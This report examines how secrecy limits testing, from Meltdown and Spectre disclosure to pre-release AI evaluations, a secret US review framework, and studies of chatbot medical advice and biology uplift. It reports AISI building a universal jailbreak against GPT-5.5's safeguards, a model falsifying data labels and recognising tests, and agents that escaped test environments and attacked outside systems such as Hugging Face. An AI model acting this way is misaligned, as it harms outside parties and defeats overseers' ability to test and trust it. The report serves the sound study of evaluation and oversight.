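Repeating this lets the program read passwords and encryption keys. A Spectre attack instead tricks another program into working ahead in a way that leaks that program's secrets. Nearly every modern processor was vulnerable to at least one of the two, and owners could not simply replace them all. The fixes had to come from the makers of processors, operating systems and browsers.

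Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and other researchers found them independently. The companies eventually agreed to disclose them on 9 January 2018. Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, was hard to patch in secret because its developers review changes on public mailing lists. They posted the Meltdown fix there from late October but presented it as protection against a lesser weakness. Outsiders wondered why such a disruptive change was moving so fast. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on a public list that AMD's chips did not need the fix, and his explanation gave clues to how the attack worked. The Register, a technology news site, published the story on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day.

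Many people who needed to prepare had not heard of the flaws until then. Intel told Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. Smaller cloud companies and the developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, also learned of them from the news. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, complained that Intel had kept the Linux teams at Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical from discussing Spectre with one another until late December. Debian, another widely used version of Linux, was left out altogether.

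Several fixes then failed on real machines. Microsoft's first update stopped some PCs with AMD processors from starting, and Microsoft suspended it for those machines within a week, blaming AMD's documentation. An update to Ubuntu, Canonical's version of Linux, also stopped some computers from starting, and Canonical replaced it within about a day. Intel's update for Spectre made some computers restart unexpectedly. Intel acknowledged this on 11 January, after customers reported it, and on 22 January told them to stop installing the update. A Windows 7 fix for Meltdown was more harmful because it let any program read and also change all of the computer's memory. The researcher Ulf Frisk disclosed this in March.

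Wider testing would probably have caught the restarts sooner, since customers reported them within days of the embargo ending. But Intel had known of the flaws for seven months and could test on its own processors, so secrecy is only part of the explanation. Everyone also lost the last six days of preparation because of the early disclosure, and the fixes changed some of the most delicate code in a computer. Testing before release did catch one serious problem, a conflict between Microsoft's update and certain antivirus programs that crashed PCs. Microsoft withheld the update from each PC until the maker of its antivirus program had confirmed compatibility.

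In 2019 the Linux developers published rules for handling embargoed hardware flaws. A company now reports the flaw to a small hardware security team, which uses an encrypted mailing list and brings in the specialists it needs. The company should also name everyone else it has told. The developers accept a written understanding to keep the flaw secret until an agreed date, but they do not sign non-disclosure agreements as representatives of Linux. Companies that sell or use Linux can name a contact who helps the team find the right people. The rules address Kroah-Hartman's complaint by letting engineers from rival companies work on one fix together.

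In July 2022, the Linux developers released fixes for Retbleed, a processor flaw they had handled under embargo, and then had to correct several mistakes in them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, explained that embargoed fixes miss the open development and automated tests that other changes go through. He delayed the next version of Linux by a week, partly for this reason.

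## How do AI companies test models before release, and what does secrecy limit?

Outsiders who test OpenAI's unreleased AI models must first sign a non-disclosure agreement, unlike Linux's developers, who agree to an embargo without signing anything. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its main competitors let a few third-party evaluators try many of their major models before release. These evaluators are outside organisations that test AI models or review a developer's safety practices. They usually get days or weeks with a model, and they see what it writes but not the calculations behind it. Secrecy explains much of what companies hide from evaluators, but less of why they give them so little time.

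### From training to release

While a company trains a model, it saves versions called checkpoints. Its researchers test these during training, and at some point other employees start using one for their work. OpenAI added new requirements for that step with GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass tests of whether it kept within the limits people set. OpenAI then restricted its use for a while before letting staff use it more widely to write and run code. A monitoring system checked the model's work and could page a person to stop it.

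Staff use is a form of real-world testing, because employees give the model real work. OpenAI based the monitoring system it launched for customers on the one it had tried internally. But these testers are all insiders, like the employees who tried Google Buzz.

Outsiders usually get involved when the model is nearly finished. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several ways they take part. Some run their own tests on a checkpoint. Specialists such as biologists try tasks from their own field and judge how much the model would help a novice. Others review OpenAI's methods, which makes sense when an experiment is too expensive to repeat. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside reviewers examined the retraining procedure over several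 weeks, and OpenAI changed it as a result.

Governments test models too. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave pre-release versions to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Each received one version close to the planned release and another that refused fewer requests about hacking. Testers need the less restricted version because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do.

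A limited release often follows. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 on real tasks before it came out, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI first released Astra to "a limited set of organizations" and promised that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days.

After general release, anyone can test the model for as long as they like. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessment still relies on public information and public products. Tests at this stage come too late to prevent a bad release, and the public version's filters and usage limits can hide what the model is able to do.

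### How long outsiders get, and how much they see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examined reports published by companies and evaluators to find out what evaluators receive before release. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers knew of no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, or four weeks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

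Evaluators mostly get black-box access. They can send the model prompts and read its answers, and sometimes the reasoning it writes before answering, but they can't examine its internal workings.

Black-box access makes rare behaviour hard to find. A language model writes text one piece at a time, calculating the probability of every possible next piece. A tester with black-box access sees only the piece it picks. Suppose the model would give a dangerous one-word answer 0.1% of the time. A tester who asked the question 100 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but one who could read the probabilities would find it on the first try.

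Those probabilities also illustrate why companies hold back. An evaluator who analyses enough of them can work out a model's size and parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues describe other ways secrets could get out. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and notes on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals if they leaked. The researchers also mention that supervising outsiders takes staff time, a drawback unrelated to secrecy.

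They propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts, answers and written reasoning; checkpoints; versions with fewer refusals; safety filters on or off | Probabilities of each continuation; retraining on the evaluator's own data | Full view of the internal calculations, with the ability to change them |
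| Information | Instructions built into the product; sensitive topics in the training data; details of safeguards | Methods behind the company's internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

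Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer Level 2 now, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried the full internal access of Level 3 on a proprietary model. But they had to rely on published reports, so some evaluators may have had better access than anyone disclosed.

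Even Level 1 of the proposal, meant for minor updates, would give evaluators about four times as long as they had with Claude Sonnet 4.

A week may also allow less testing than it sounds. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits. Long tests are also expensive. In one AISI exercise, a model must complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded once in ten attempts, each of which could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0.3% to 45%. The best result on record was three successes in ten, but ten attempts are too few to show which model is better.

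Companies also set the terms of outside testing. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and can influence an assessment's timing and scope. OpenAI also reviews what evaluators such as METR publish. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' good side because access is voluntary. He thinks this explains the short testing windows and limited access. He may well be right, since evaluators who can't insist on more time get only what the release schedule leaves them.

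### From six months to a few days

Testers used to get more time. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a later and more capable OpenAI model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI shortened testing to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI also had no obvious new reason to keep secrets from testers it had already trusted with GPT-4.

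The six months may include testing by OpenAI's own staff, which would explain why Charnock and colleagues found no period of outside testing longer than four weeks.

One person who knew about the GPT-4 tests said testers found dangerous capabilities only after two months, Windows Central reported. Testers with a few days would have missed them unless their methods had improved a great deal. OpenAI says its methods have improved that much. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, credited automated tests and said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

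Automation probably makes up for some of the lost time, because a computer can rerun an existing test much faster than people can. It helps less with dangers that nobody has written a test for yet. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

The Financial Times also reported that a former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to test one version of a model and release another, while OpenAI said the two versions were nearly identical. Longer testing windows could make this problem worse, since a company may keep changing a model throughout the four weeks that evaluators spend on an earlier checkpoint. If the company stops changing the model instead, it delays the release.

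Short windows have continued in 2026. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive people, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for OpenAI's previous model. However, Astra wrote in 41% to 51% of samples that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved well because it recognised a possible test. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* concludes that, given this and the short window, the low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra "either way".

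AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent carrying out multi-step tasks. According to the system card, limited testing time reduced the depth of AISI's analysis, but the card does not explain why time was limited.

More time would not solve the problem of models recognising tests. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators also need access to models' internals. These might show that a model is holding back even when its answers don't. Secrecy is one of the limits on this access, because a model's internal calculations are among the information companies guard most closely.

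### GPT-5.5's final safeguards

Outside testers can find a serious fault in a model and still leave the released product unchecked, as happened with AISI's work on GPT-5.5. OpenAI had added safeguards to stop the public from using the model for cyberattacks. It asked AISI to try to defeat them and supplied malicious requests that the safeguards were supposed to block.

In six hours, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got harmful answers to all of those requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI was supposed to verify the final setup but couldn't because of what OpenAI calls "a configuration issue in the version provided", and OpenAI released the model without that check.

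OpenAI also hired other outside experts to attack the safeguards, and reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had confirmed. This is useful evidence that OpenAI repaired known weaknesses, but weaker evidence about unknown ones, because safeguards that block known attacks may not block new ones. In AISI's test, skilled newcomers needed six hours to break an earlier version, but AISI could not repeat that measurement on the version people would use.

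In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He acknowledged that the new safeguards might be sound and that OpenAI could also catch attackers by monitoring accounts.

Secrecy does not seem to have caused the gap. OpenAI had given AISI the model, a less restricted copy and the test requests, and the only reason on record is a technical mistake. A short delay might have been enough to fix it, but no rule obliged OpenAI to wait. The Navy kept the Mark 6 exploder from the people who could have tested it, whereas AISI had access to the model but had the wrong settings.

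### Testing before the final checkpoint

Apollo Research now argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that testing a finished model for scheming comes too late, even when testers have plenty of time. A scheming model pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities.

A scheming model can pass tests of its final version only if it is careful enough to avoid obvious misbehaviour while people are watching and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to predict what it would do elsewhere. A half-trained version may be clumsier, so warning signs could appear during training and then vanish before release. In 2025, Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 practised strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied.

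The developer's own repairs could also hide the signs. If researchers notice a model reasoning about how to cheat, they might retrain it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds the model may have learned mainly to hide such reasoning, and an evaluator who saw only the final version would have no way of knowing.

Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test checkpoints during training, inspect the training data and read a log of the changes developers made when something went wrong. This would expose some of a company's most valuable secrets. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a company can keep it on its own computers and restrict how much leaves. A better training method might fit into a sentence or two, and an evaluator who learns it can't forget it. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data from between two checkpoints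 that behave very differently. Developers could also run Apollo's tests themselves and send back the results. (Others propose secure enclaves, which are isolated hardware that hides a computation, or evaluators who work inside the company.)

This argument warrants some caution. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training, and notes that nobody has yet seen scheming emerge in the wild. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments, so it would benefit if companies adopted them. But its point about timing is strong. Evaluators could work while training continued, without delaying the release, so a company could not easily refuse by citing its schedule. The main obstacles would then be secrecy and evaluators' need to work out how to do these tests well.

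A simpler reason to test earlier is that a model can do damage before release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or internal tests. In July 2026, days before Axios quoted him, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during a safety test.

### Claude Mythos Preview and limited release

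A limited release is a partial field trial. Chosen customers use the model for their own work, as Ford's fleet customers did with its aluminium truck beds, and the company can correct faults before releasing the model more widely. OpenAI continued testing GPT-5.6's safeguards during a preview period. But companies usually choose organisations they trust, whose use can show how well a model works for honest users but reveals much less about what criminals would try.

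Anthropic stopped at this stage with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Transformer reported that only American organisations and AISI had access. The National Security Agency, which does electronic spying for the United States, was reportedly using the model, but CISA, which helps defend the country's civilian networks, reportedly didn't have it. Central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that the restriction put them at a disadvantage.

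Anthropic was cautious because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Transformer judged GPT-5.5 to be about as capable, or slightly less so, yet OpenAI offered it to the public, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests and letting vetted security professionals make some of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that Anthropic had a less flattering motive, saying that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping control of AI. He was talking about a competitor, and AISI's results give some independent support to the concern about hacking.

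AISI tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic deployed it and later received a newer checkpoint. The institute tracks how quickly AI models are getting better at hacking, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trends it had been following. AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend. Outsiders therefore learned from the restricted model that governments might have less time to prepare their defences than they had expected.

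Mythos Preview was therefore restricted but not very secret. People knew that it existed, who some of its users were, and roughly how well it could hack. The restriction still limited testing, because users in most of the world could not try the model on their own systems or in their own languages. GPT-5.5 was exposed to far more users, but the public was also the first to encounter its final safeguards, which AISI had been unable to check. Anthropic's approach depended on preventing others from getting the model, and Transformer took a leak involving Mythos that same week as a sign that the company's security was inadequate.

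### Tests without the internet

Safety concerns have also made some tests less realistic. AI agents browse websites, install software and send messages, so the most realistic way to test them is on the live internet, where mistakes affect real people.

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or using acted on outside systems without permission. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, according to Fortune (2026), and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter isolation for Astra and similar models. In October, Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trained its most advanced models without live internet access.

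Armed forces also test secret radar settings in shielded chambers, but they do it to keep rivals from listening. The AI companies cut the connection so that their agents couldn't reach anyone else's computers, a reason that would apply even to a developer with no secrets.

The loss of realism is similar in both cases. Developers can replace the internet with saved pages and simulated websites, but these lack the unexpected changes, the full range of odd forms and broken links, and the strangers that an agent would encounter online. An agent may also notice that the websites are fake. That would be a particular problem with models like Astra, which already suspect they are in a test about half the time.

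Outside evaluators face the same choice. During a routine cyber test, AISI found an agent behaving in unauthorised ways. On 1 October, AISI described changes to make its own test environment more secure. Chan told Axios that tighter isolation and better monitoring help, but that it is hard to build a secure environment for something much smarter than its builders.

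## What changes when the government's own AI tests are secret?

In 2026 the US government began keeping its AI tests secret, whereas usually it is developers who hide a product from people who could test it. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to submit their most capable models for review before release. The tests are classified, and the White House has shown the rules of the review only to selected companies.

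### What the order asks for

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. Benchmarking here means scoring models on a standard set of tasks that measure "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model did.

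Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days, under confidentiality and non-disclosure requirements, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The nonprofit Protect Democracy, which is suing to see the framework, calls the 30 days "exclusive access" in its *Complaint* (2026). The order doesn't use the word "exclusive", but the 30 days do come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't define a trusted partner, so it is unclear whether a third-party evaluator such as Apollo Research would have to wait.

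A draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued this would slow product releases, so pressure to release quickly explains the shorter 30-day period better than secrecy does. Thirty days is about 21 business days, slightly more than the EU's code of practice recommends for outside evaluators and far more than they usually get.

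The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, but companies may still hesitate to refuse a review. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

### Did the government's testers stop publishing?

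Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the main federal tester of AI models. It is part of NIST, the government's standards institute. It had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and reported security weaknesses in those models.

CAISI published less about American models. The Miami Herald reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's list of CAISI news shows only a handful of reports on particular models. After CAISI helped find security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025, the companies described the fixes in their blog posts, according to NIST (2025). So outsiders already depended on the companies for much of what they knew about these tests.

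On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The newspaper cited unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Later that month Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) relies on the Journal's report, so it does not independently confirm it. In November the Associated Press wrote that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

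In July CAISI published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it later posted an item on the next version, GLM-5.3. Both models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI has also asked for public comments on draft testing guidance by February 2027. These publications are inconsistent with a complete pause. They would fit a narrower one covering American companies' unreleased models, but the evidence that officials ordered any pause still comes from unnamed sources.

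CAISI's independence is also in doubt. It has no permanent leader, and its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Pentagon's test office has more legal protection because its director also answers to Congress.

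### What is known about the framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and went through it with AI companies three days later. It planned to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed on those meetings.

Sources told Axios' *Scoop* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, though The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering including them. Officials from several agencies would review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit them as close to release as possible.

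During the 30 days, employees would have limited access to the model. The developer would have to keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Axios did not report how many employees would lose access, or whether safety testers would keep theirs.

### How a review could reduce a company's own testing

The government wants a model at about the time the company's employees would normally be trying it in their own work. Suppose 2,000 employees each give the model ten tasks a day. In 21 working days they would run 420,000 tasks and have a 98.5% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. If only 100 employees keep access, they would run 21,000 tasks, and the chance would fall to 19%.

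These figures are invented, and they exaggerate the advantage of the larger group, because colleagues tend to use a model in similar ways.

A company could avoid the loss by finishing its own tests before adding 30 days for the review, but this would delay the release. If it fits the review into its existing schedule instead, staff lose access to the model in the last weeks, when it is most like the one customers will get. Competition makes the second choice tempting, and competition has reportedly led OpenAI to shorten its tests before.

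The storage and logging rules suggest that the limits on staff are meant to prevent theft or leaks of the model. If so, confidentiality directly reduces internal testing. Safety is another possible reason, since OpenAI had disclosed shortly before the August meeting that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody has reported how much testing any company has lost.

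In return, people with knowledge that companies lack test the model. A company can measure whether its model breaks into a simulated network, but it can't easily tell how much the model would help a foreign intelligence service that is already good at hacking. The NSA is much better placed to judge. Its findings could also help the company fix the model before release, if officials share them.

However, the order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. Expert testers looking for those might not notice that a model gives bad medical advice or deceives its users. The government's review could therefore replace some of the broad, everyday testing by employees with deeper testing of one danger.

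### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), sent to four federal agencies on 7 August, asks for the framework's text, participants and legal basis. It also asks about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse created under the same order to find software flaws and coordinate their repair.

One of the four agencies, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), replied that it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September and asked the court to speed up the release. The group said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or the threshold for a covered model. The White House's science office soon produced 132 pages, but nearly all the useful content was blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

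On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the terms AI companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE, and the legal authority for both programs. ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

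| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security; the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act; privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act; confidential business information |

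The national security ground, Exemption 1, applies to properly classified information. But in August an unnamed White House official declined to reveal the framework, telling Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy took this as an admission that the framework was not classified.

The two positions are hard but not impossible to reconcile. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified the document later. It may also have classified only part of it, although ONCD maintained that it could not separate any part for release. The claim of privilege, which protects internal deliberations and legal advice, fits the draft order better than a finished framework that officials had already reviewed with companies.

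ONCD listed no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

Testers have a good reason to hide their questions. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can answer 40% of them unaided. If the developer trains it on half the answers, it will score 70%. On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer might prefer a low score and could train the model to fail the known questions. In either case, the score would no longer show what the model can do.

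Testers can hide questions without hiding the whole program, though. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation grades models on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, and the public knows that it exists. (Secure enclaves could also keep the questions hidden from the developer.)

Cyber findings can also help attackers. If a report explained how a model broke into a common type of server, criminals could copy the method before anyone fixed the servers. The names of trusted partners are sensitive too, because a spy could try to steal an unreleased model from the partner with the weakest security. ONCD says it is withholding the names because they come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes.

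However, outsiders can't check what a secret review covers. Independent evaluators don't know whether officials test for the behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so they may repeat those tests or wrongly assume that officials have run them. By contrast, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack about six weeks after it happened. On the same day, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. These publications show that companies and evaluators can disclose a lot about AI hacking, although an attack that is over is safer to describe than a weakness that still exists.

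Companies outside the process also can't prepare for it. A small developer that doesn't know what counts as "state-of-the-art" can't tell whether its next model will need secure storage and a month's review. This may affect only a few firms, mainly those about to catch up with the leaders, because Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and he wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together. That seems sensible, because the NSA can keep its attack methods secret while CAISI publishes what other testers need.

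### What the government could publish

Most of the risks apply to particular details, so officials could publish a good deal without them.

| Part of the review | Risk of publishing all of it | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for companies | Slight, since officials have already shared them with companies | Procedures, deadlines, storage rules and limits on staff access |
| Threshold for a covered model | Developers could train models to score just below it | The kinds of ability that count, without exact scores |
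| Test questions | Developers could train on them | Topics, number of questions and method of scoring |
| Results | Attackers could use weaknesses that nobody has fixed | General findings at release, and details after repairs |
| Trusted partners | Spies could target them, and rivals could see customer lists | Selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry |
| Legal authority | None apparent | The laws the government relies on, without its lawyers' advice |

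The rules for companies are the easiest to publish. If they contain classified thresholds, officials could black those out, as drug companies do with trade secrets in the trial protocols they publish in Europe.

The government could also disclose which version of a model it tested, for how long, and whether it checked the final safeguards. This would help outsiders spot gaps like the one before GPT-5.5's release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 already describes the scope of its tests, the benchmarks it used and how it ran them. Publishing these details was less risky than it would be for a secret model, because anyone could download GLM-5.2 and test it. Still, the government can describe test conditions without revealing how to carry out an attack.

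Publishing results requires more care, since criminals can learn from even a bare score which model is best at hacking. But companies usually advertise the abilities of the models they release anyway, and AISI has published how often GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company's network.

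## How well do simulations and internal tests predict what happens in use?

AISI's simulated attack on a company's network is a substitute for a real one. Developers who want secrecy rely on such substitutes, along with written exams and trials by their own staff. To learn how well a substitute predicts real use, researchers can compare its results with those of a more realistic test of the same product. The Pentagon has done this for many weapons, and researchers have recently done it for a few AI models.

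### Weapons that had passed earlier tests

An American weapon normally goes through developmental testing, which often checks little more than whether it meets its written requirements, before typical troops try it in operational testing. *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), found that 30 of 83 operational tests in fiscal 2016 revealed significant problems that nobody had known about. DOT&E counted a problem as significant if it could hurt the office's verdict on the weapon.

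| Fiscal year | What DOT&E counted | Number with new significant problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 44 programs that had significant problems | 12 (27%) |
| 2014 | 48 programs that underwent operational testing | 18 (38%) |
| 2016 | 83 operational tests | 30 (36%) |

The 2013 count leaves out programs without significant problems, so the table does not show a trend. In the other 53 tests of 2016, operational testing found no significant problems that weren't already known. Earlier testing was therefore a good guide in about 64% of that year's tests.

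More thorough testing beforehand could have caught most of the new problems. DOT&E judged that developmental testing should have caught 35 of the 49 new problems in 2016, and that earlier testing could not have found 11 of the 27 in 2014. Roughly 30% to 40% of the new problems therefore depended on realistic use to show up.

Some problems appeared because the users or the surroundings changed. One ship's sonar detected torpedoes well with highly skilled operators but fell short of its performance goals with typical crews. DOT&E's 2013 review described a submarine sonar that a coding error made almost useless in waters with strong echoes, which the early tests had avoided. The Navy had also tried out a set of submarine-hunting buoys in only one kind of environment, and crews found in operational testing that targets could look very different elsewhere. The Mark 6 exploder's live trial off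 Rhode Island was similarly limited to one environment.

DOT&E blamed late discoveries on managers who focused too much on budgets and schedules, not on secrecy. The office had some incentive to show that operational testing was worthwhile, but it named the programs and described many of the faults, so the armed services could have challenged any exaggeration.

### Medical advice from chatbots

AI models do very well on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to imagine themselves in the scenario, list the conditions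 they suspected and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each used an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another AI model played the patient.

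| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Access to a chatbot did not help people, even though the models contained a great deal of knowledge. The control group chose the right action about as often as people with a chatbot and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

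The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message lacked necessary details. People also failed to use much of what the models told them. On average a model suggested about two conditions, only a third of them correct, and people were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told it was an emergency and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

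The simulated patients missed most of this. They did better than real people and varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one, so the 300 simulated conversations amounted to far fewer than 300 independent trials. Simulated patients' performance on a scenario only weakly predicted how often real people would choose the right action, and did not predict whether they would name a relevant condition.

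Exam questions also predicted poorly how well people would do when using the models. The researchers picked 236 questions from a standard medical benchmark to match the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a topic, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

The participants were not ill, and someone who really had a frightening headache might question a chatbot more or less carefully than they did. The models are also more than two years old, and newer ones may well be better at asking for missing details. But Bean and colleagues thought it was unclear whether higher exam scores would lead to better results with real users.

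### Novices in a biology laboratory

Written tests can exaggerate a model's dangers as well as its benefits. AI companies and governments worry that models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices do physical laboratory work. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

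The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August, all without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

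Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Because only nine people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

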